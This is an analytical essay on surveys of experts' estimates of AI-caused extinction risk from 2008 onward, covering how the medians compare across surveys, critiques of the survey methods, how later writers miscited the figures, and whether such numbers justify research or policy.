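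The steady median before 2024 was just as misleading. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. A median does not change when answers already above it rise.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* misreports the 2016 median, a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, as 5% of experts predicting one. Sophos made a similar mistake with the 18% average. In 2022, nearly half of the researchers surveyed gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more.

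### A closer match for the 2012–2013 poll

The question about five outcomes allows a better comparison with Müller and Bostrom than with Oxford, because the wording and the statistic are nearly the same. These are the mean answers:

| Outcome | Müller and Bostrom, all | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | AI Impacts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% | 26% |
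| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 8% | 14% |

The first and last columns are very similar, and in both the two bad outcomes add up to 31%. Part of this similarity must be luck, since the earlier total depended on how many AGI participants happened to reply. The most-cited authors are more like people who publish at leading venues, and they gave the bad outcomes only 21%. Researchers may have become more worried over the decade, or the most-cited researchers may worry less than their junior colleagues. It is impossible to tell which, because only 29 of the most-cited authors answered and no survey asked the same people at both dates.

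### Specialists in AI risk, forecasters and a Harvard audience

People outside this series gave a much wider range of figures. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got answers from 44 people who worked on the long-term effects of AI at his institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few similar organisations. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

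In the same year, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 75 people in AI safety and governance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, or about 5% within 50 years, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The mean without a time limit was 23%. These figures were lower than Bensinger's, although the survey's definition also covered the misuse of AI, which should have made them higher.

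Part of the difference comes from who replied. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from his own institute, and their median was 70%. Only one of the 43 who gave an affiliation in the other survey worked there. But among Bensinger's respondents from other named organisations, the median was still 26%. The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger asked for a probability, while Clarke and his colleagues offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Two surveys of similar specialists in the same year gave medians of 10% and 30%, so a match at 5% between the Oxford and AI Impacts surveys deserves little weight.

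The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best later comparison for the Oxford survey because it covered the same outcome and deadline, extinction caused by AI before 2100. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade article, puts the tournament's figure near 3%, which was the median for AI experts and is fairly close to the 2008 estimate. The median for superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, was 0.38%, about a thirteenth of the Oxford figure. Their records were on short-term questions, so they do not prove that the lower figure is more accurate.

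Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked for the chance of a less extreme outcome, an AI-caused disaster killing at least 10% of the world's population. That would be some 800 million people, so the closest Oxford question is the one about a billion deaths, not extinction.

"Catastrophe" can mean far less than either. In an MIT FutureTech study, which is IDM's main subject, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, and more than $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

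At the other extreme, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who attended a talk on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, they answered a question about extinction or disempowerment adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%, about ten times the median for researchers. The organisers had offered ranges instead of asking for a number and added a qualification about AI progress being "unimpeded", but they also considered their self-selected audience a likely cause of the gap. The Oxford participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and nobody knows what published AI researchers would have answered in 2008.

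### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

The 2023 results led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and several researchers objected. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, and he thought almost any answer to these could be used to support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies to the question about five outcomes and to Müller and Bostrom's question, but not to the direct questions, which don't assume that HLMI will be built. The median answer to the general direct question was also 5%.

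Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do, or when. Such questions inevitably combine answers about different machines, and the early surveys had the same problem. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

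AI Impacts replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please the people who provide it. Its staff tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered. They also asked half of the respondents about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. When they expanded the survey from two venues to six, the answers about extreme risk barely changed. None of this shows how researchers in AI ethics would have answered, but their answers would change the median for the whole field only if there were a great many of them.

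In its reply, AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. In 2023 Grace had guessed that much of the "extremely bad" answer referred to disasters on the scale of extinction, since the direct questions gave similar medians. The similar medians were weak support for this, because the direct questions also covered disempowerment. If only half of a respondent's 5% is for extinction, their answer to the Oxford question would be 2.5% at most.

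Both sides agree that the numbers are guesses. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis and wants funding for research that would. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates, useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. One survey with a median well above zero is enough to disprove this, whether the median is 3% or 10%. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the estimates, since someone can think a disaster 5% likely and still be more concerned about harm that is already happening.

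### Why 5% came up again

AI researchers' estimates vary widely, which counts against one possible explanation, that people who understand AI respond to the same facts and arguments and so independently reach about the same estimate. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the essayist Hanania gives the quartiles for the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. A quarter of the researchers were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, and Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

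Medians can still be stable when individuals disagree this much. If AI Impacts samples the same community twice, it should get roughly the same median, whether the community is right or wrong. The repeated 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 is therefore good evidence that the median opinion among published researchers is stable. But the three results are not independent evidence of the risk itself, and they add little support to the 2008 estimate, which came from a different group.

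Another possibility is that people choose 5% as a conventional figure for a danger they consider unlikely but too serious to dismiss. The Oxford participants also gave 5% to extinction by nanotech weapons, although the arguments for that risk are quite different. Even the median for catastrophe within 50 years in Clarke's survey was 5%. Convention explains why answers collect at 5% and 10% instead of 4% or 7%, and why changing the deadline can leave the median unchanged, but not why the median researcher chose 5% over the equally familiar 1%. The median opinion probably lay around 3% to 8%, with rounding making it look more exact and more constant than it was.

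The last explanation is influence, since someone who has read that experts put the risk at 5% may repeat the figure when asked. AI Impacts has included links to its earlier surveys in its invitations, though it says that the linked pages do not feature extinction prominently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives a good example of what repetition might look like. It reports answers from 241 AI models to the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers probably echoed the models' training data, including published polls. Human researchers give far more varied answers, so most of them are not simply repeating a figure they have read.

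The dates also suggest that earlier surveys did not influence later answers. Few of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 are likely to have seen the Oxford survey, a five-page report. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, although they were the least likely to know about earlier surveys. The 5% figure received most of its publicity in January 2024. If researchers had been copying it, the median should have stayed at 5% that December, but it rose to 10%.

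Rounding and repeated sampling of one community are therefore enough to explain why the medians from 2016 to 2023 agree. Rounding and chance are enough to explain the match with 2008. If survey medians for a risk of this size nearly always fall on 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and each is equally likely, two unrelated surveys will agree about one time in five.

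## How later writers cited and discounted the figures

Later writers had reason to treat the early figures cautiously, because the 5% estimate appearing more than once did not confirm it. Some repeated the numbers without the original warnings. More careful writers cited the surveys only to argue that the subject deserves study, but specialists in risk assessment and some philosophers doubt that the numbers can support even that argument.

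### Bostrom's article and book

Bostrom cited the 2008 survey in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (*Global Policy*, 2013). He wrote that people who have examined the subject typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement. In a footnote he gave the survey's 19% median for extinction as an example. He called the survey an informal poll of mainly academic experts on catastrophic risks, and warned that their views might not represent those of experts more widely.

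The footnote improved on the original report by adding a warning about who answered the survey. But Bostrom left out how the report treated blank answers and its advice to take the results with a grain of salt. He also used the survey's extinction figure to support a claim about existential catastrophe, which is broader, so the survey points to an estimate near the top of his range or above it.

His conclusion hardly depends on the survey, and he could have made the same argument if the median had been 2%. He allowed that the most reasonable estimate might be much higher or lower than 10–20%, and argued that even a small probability matters because so much would be lost.

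In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom charted the average probabilities that respondents to the newer poll gave to the five outcomes. He wrote that small samples, selection bias and, above all, the unreliability of the opinions ruled out any strong conclusion. He drew only the weak conclusion that a wide range of outcomes, including some as bad as human extinction, may have a significant chance, and that the subject is worth a closer look. The book's main case for the danger comes in later chapters on the goals and powers a superintelligence might have, and does not use the poll.

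### Later estimates beside those of 2008

In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote a report on twelve risks to civilisation for the Global Challenges Foundation. Toby Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020. Aird's database lists estimates from both alongside the medians from the Oxford conference, so readers can compare them. Aird had not read the 2015 report and took its definition of the outcome from Beard, Rowe and Fox.

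| Cause | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Pamlin and Armstrong: extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons only) | 0.01% | Part of 2% for other human-made risks |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 19% | None listed | 17% |

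Both later columns cover more than extinction, so anyone who shared the 2008 respondents' opinions should have given higher figures. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates are instead 500 times lower than the survey's for nanotechnology and natural pandemics, and 200 times lower for nuclear war. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is ten times lower. AI is the only danger in the table for which neither later estimate is clearly below the survey's, though Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0–10% is too wide to count as agreement.

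The respondents may have been wrong about AI. Historical records and models can lower estimates of the risk from disease or nuclear winter, but nobody has similar evidence for superintelligence. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that gave probabilities for existential hazards and found that 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

The estimates of total risk agree much better than the estimates for individual causes. In the review article *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's overall estimate is similar to the 19% from 2008. He says that both are subjective, but does not mention that the 19% is a median, that the survey was informal or that nobody knows how many people answered. The match is weak support for either figure, because Ord worked at the institute that ran the survey and lectured at the conference where it took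 place. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are "unlikely to be very independent", because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length.

### Effective-altruism writing and Wikipedia

In 2017 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective-altruism movement, cited the poll's 19% estimate to illustrate his claim that many experts put the chance of extinction in the next century at between 1% and 20%. He described it as an informal poll at a conference on catastrophic risks. His own estimate was lower, and Aird records it as probably at least 3%.

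Aird's database preserves more context than most citations do. He labels the 5% and the 19% as medians for extinction by 2100 and notes that the report plots the individual answers. He leaves out the *Stern Review*'s figure because its authors did not mean it as an estimate, although Beard and colleagues treat it as one.

A reader can easily lose that context again in one copy of the database. It has a column of "subjective quality" weights, which someone else may have added. The 2008 survey has a weight of 10, forecasts on the website Metaculus have 3, and the other six estimates of total risk that the sheet converts to a common period have 1 each. The sheet also gives an unweighted average of 18.2% for a century and an unweighted median of 17.6%. If someone applied the weights, the survey would have 10 of the total 19, so the weighted median would be the survey's own answer, 20.5% after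 conversion to a full century. A survey of many people may deserve more weight than one person's opinion, but nobody knows how many people this one included. The eight estimates also mix extinction with other outcomes; Rees's 50%, for example, includes the end of present civilisation.

Wikipedia's article on global catastrophe scenarios has carried a shorter version, in which a 2008 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute estimated a 5% probability of extinction by superintelligence by 2100. The outcome and date are correct, but a reader could conclude that the institute calculated the 5%, when it was the median answer on forms filled in at a conference.

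### Common mistakes

Later writers most often change the description of the people who answered the survey. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls them "global catastrophic risk experts". This description probably comes from the organisers, since the Future of Humanity Institute announced before the event that it would host "a number of leading experts" on different risks. That was accurate for the speakers, but the survey went to participants in general, and even the speakers were mostly experts on something other than AI. An expert on catastrophic risk may be an authority on asteroids, so readers who see that label beside the 5% for AI will give the figure more credit than it deserves.

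Oxford University's archive entry for Sandberg and Bostrom's report could also give the report too much authority. It lists the peer-review status as "Reviewed (other)" without explaining what kind of review this was, although the abstract in the same entry calls the survey informal.

Writers also report estimates of existential catastrophe as estimates of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh attributes to Ord a one in ten chance of "extinction from unaligned AI", but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh does say early on that he may use the two terms interchangeably. The same substitution would turn Müller and Bostrom's 18% into a figure for extinction, which none of their respondents gave. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of humanity. One of her reasons is that humanity will inevitably die out at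 some point, so extinction alone cannot make an event an existential catastrophe.

The 18% in Müller and Bostrom's poll is a mean, but it is also easy to mistake for a median. Beard and colleagues write that most surveys of this type use the median response as their prediction, and they cite the poll as an example. The poll does give medians for its dates. Means and medians can differ widely. In July 2019, the median Metaculus forecast of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the mean was 8%.

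A newer mistake is to present old answers as new. In August 2025 Müller and Bostrom's 2016 paper appeared on a public preprint server, and at least one machine-written summary then described its data from 2012 and 2013 as a new study. The paper's first page names the 2016 book it was published in and the short version of 2014. But the abstract has no survey date, and its stated aim is to find out what probability the best experts "currently" assign to the arrival of HLMI. Anyone who summarised only the abstract would naturally take "currently" to mean 2025. The mistake matters because the answers predate almost all of the progress that a reader in 2025 would have in mind.

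### Verdicts on the methods

Tonn and Stiefel wrote in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013) that researchers and commissions had called the risk of human extinction high, but that none of their estimates came from a rigorous method suited to the task. This criticism covers the 2008 survey, whose organisers asked people for a number, a method Tonn and Stiefel call simple elicitation. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Estimation of existential risk* lists both the paper and the survey in its bibliography.

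On the 2008 form, a person who knew almost nothing about AI had to write a single number or leave the row blank. Beard and colleagues consider one alternative, evidential reasoning, that lets people say how little they know. An assessor takes one piece of evidence at a time and records how far it supports survival and how far it supports extinction. In their example, human adaptability to environmental change might give 30% support to survival for the next 1,000 years and 10% to extinction. The remaining 60% stays unassigned because this evidence does not bear on it. The assessor then uses a mathematical rule to combine the results for all the evidence.

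Tonn and Stiefel recommend combining several methods, but the inputs remain opinions whatever the method. A more elaborate procedure lets others see and correct the reasoning, but it cannot supply the missing evidence about superintelligence. The lack of a rigorous estimate is no reason to think the risk is low.

Beard and colleagues credit Sandberg and Bostrom with admitting the limits of the 2008 survey and quote their whole warning about biases. They count the survey as five of their 66 sources because they list its figures for different hazards separately. They give two reasons why a group might estimate better than one person. If every respondent has some slight insight and judges independently, errors tend to cancel out, and the group's median moves towards the truth as the group grows. Individual biases may also cancel out. Neither works if everyone shares the same bias or has just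 heard the same lectures, in which case more respondents only make the wrong answer look more stable. Beard and colleagues consider independence hard to ensure because people often fill in these surveys at conferences.

They rate opinion surveys as medium for rigour and low for both handling uncertainty and usefulness, and prefer methods in which people explain and revise their answers. They describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease killing a billion people. The specialists at first disputed that it could happen. Manheim then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what properties such a disease would need. Most of them then reached a useful degree of agreement. One still thought it impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always be enough, a reason that critics can examine.

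Beard and colleagues also praise the UN climate panel for stating its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability. Reported that way, the 2008 result might have been "5%, very low confidence". One objection to their programme is that discussion may not settle disagreements, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

Seth Baum, who had led the AGI-09 survey, replied to Beard and colleagues in 2020. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary of the reply on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's website, he points out that the probability of a catastrophe always depends on how severe an event must be to qualify. The 2008 medians for nuclear war, for example, fall steeply as the death toll rises.

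Baum also noticed that the methods Beard and colleagues rate highly are the difficult ones. Their ratings run from very low to high. If these count as 0 to 3 points, and the scores for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness are added up, the pattern is clear:

| Ease of use | Methods | Average quality, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Doomsday-type arguments, simple extrapolation, one person's opinion | 1.8 |
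| Medium | Fault trees, opinion surveys, prediction markets | 4.3 |
| Low | Bayesian networks, weighted surveys, structured discussion | 5.8 |
| Very low | Adapting large scientific models | 9.0 |

Opinion surveys score 4 out of 9. The ratings are themselves informal judgements, so the decimals mean little.

Beard and colleagues replied to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreeing with him but seeing "low hanging fruit" in the choice and use of methods. According to the highlights in an online discussion of the exchange, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, they accept that rigorous methods tend to be harder to use but think researchers could easily choose and apply methods better. The 2008 survey supports their view, since Sandberg and Bostrom could have added the number of respondents, the questionnaire and the quartiles in perhaps one more page.

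ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher David Thorstad among the critics who consider Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. In a 2023 paper, Thorstad instead asks what follows if high estimates are correct. He gives the 19% from the Oxford conference as an example of such pessimism, and argues that pessimism weakens the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

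His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of ending humanity. If people survive this century, the total they can expect, including this century, is v ÷ r. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. The project is therefore worth:

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk, whatever its level, would be worth only one century of human life, because the same danger would return in the next. If the risk were 20% per century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries after this one.

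The usual reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, survivors can expect about 1,000 more centuries, and the project is worth 200 times as much as in the simple model. But nobody in the early surveys estimated the risk after 2100, so people who give this reply need another source for the lower figure. Thorstad's argument also doesn't weaken the ordinary reasons for preventing a disaster, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people would be an emergency even if humanity had no long future to lose.

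### Do the surveys justify research?

The main defence of citing such weak figures has three steps:

- A rough number is better than an unstated one.
- Even a heavily discounted number leaves a risk worth studying.
- The surveys therefore justify research.

Stating a number can help people disagree productively. After Ord published his 10% estimate for AI, James Fodor replied with 0.05% for one route to catastrophe. Fodor said that nobody should take his estimates very seriously and that he gave them largely to show how far he disagreed. Because both men explained their reasoning, readers could look for the assumptions behind the 200-fold difference. They can't do this with the 5% estimate from 2008, because the respondents' reasons are missing.

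A published number can also look more certain than the opinion behind it. Aird's database lists an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. Beside it, Aird includes Christiano's remarks that "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number" and that he would give different numbers if asked again. Someone who averages the column will leave those remarks out. A rough number is therefore better than none when the reasons come with it, or when readers can see how rough it is. Baum adds that decision-makers are often less interested in the number than in the analysis behind it, and the 2008 survey offers very little analysis.

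The second step depends on how a person discounts. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction by AI is one in a million, and gives the survey's 5% a weight of 10% and their own view 90%. An ordinary weighted average gives:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.0001% ≈ 0.5%

Discounting the survey with an ordinary weighted average can never give zero if the survey has any weight. Someone could just as well average the logarithms of the odds, which is also a standard way to combine opinions. With the same weights, this gives about 0.0003%, or three in a million, roughly 1,700 times lower than the ordinary average. The ordinary average makes sense if there is a 10% chance that the respondents' figure is correct, but someone who regards the survey as one unreliable opinion among several has no reason to believe that.

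A reader might also give the survey no weight. Evidence should change a belief only if it would probably have looked different had the belief been false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that AI is a serious danger, with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a 99% chance that it is no danger at all. The reader's estimate of the extinction risk is then 0.1%. Suppose also that a survey at a conference on catastrophes would have a 60% chance of producing a median near 5% if the danger were real, and a 50% chance if it were not. The survey then raises the reader's 1% to about 1.2%, and the estimate of extinction to about 0.12%. If the conference would have given the same answer either way, the estimate stays at 0.1%.

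Readers who discount the survey's figures can still give extinction a probability above zero, but they have to base it on their own judgement of the arguments, because the survey doesn't establish a minimum. The strongest reason to keep some probability comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who argued that a person who concludes the danger is negligible may have reasoned badly. Their argument doesn't depend on any survey.

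Whether the remaining risk is worth studying depends on what the study could achieve. Suppose a research programme cost $10 million and removed one hundredth of the risk, a fraction that is also a guess. If the risk were 0.5%, the programme would save 400,000 lives on average, or one for every $25. If it were three in a million, the programme would save about 240, or one for every $42,000. That might still be worthwhile, but spending the money on health or nuclear safety might save more people. An introductory page for effective altruists, which recommends Bostrom's 2013 article, includes a similar objection that the risks may be so unlikely and so poorly understood that other work does more good for the money.

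The last step is the weakest, because the case for research does not need the surveys. It depends on whether the arguments about badly chosen goals are plausible, and a median of 5% does not make them so. The surveys do add evidence that a number of informed people took the danger seriously, which is useful to a funder or minister with no time to study the arguments. Michie's 1972 poll had already provided some evidence of that kind without putting a percentage on the risk.

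Baum argues that an action that reduces a risk without any downside is good whatever the size of the risk, and that numbers matter only when they affect a decision. This fits the case for research well because, although research always costs something, a modest programme comes close to reducing risk without a downside.

Much more drastic responses need a more reliable estimate. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the field for relying on expected values under deep uncertainty and on simple lists of threats. They warn of "response risk", the danger that researchers will recommend measures that do more harm than good. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions the related worry that people could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian government.

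Whether a policy does more good than harm can then depend on the size of the estimate. For example, a hypothetical ban on advanced AI might remove the whole risk of extinction but also prevent medical advances that would have saved 100 million people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the ban would save more lives than it lost if the risk was above 1.25%. At the 5% from the 2008 survey, it would save 400 million people on average, four times as many as would die without the medical advances. At the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in 2022, it would save only about 30 million and do more harm than good.
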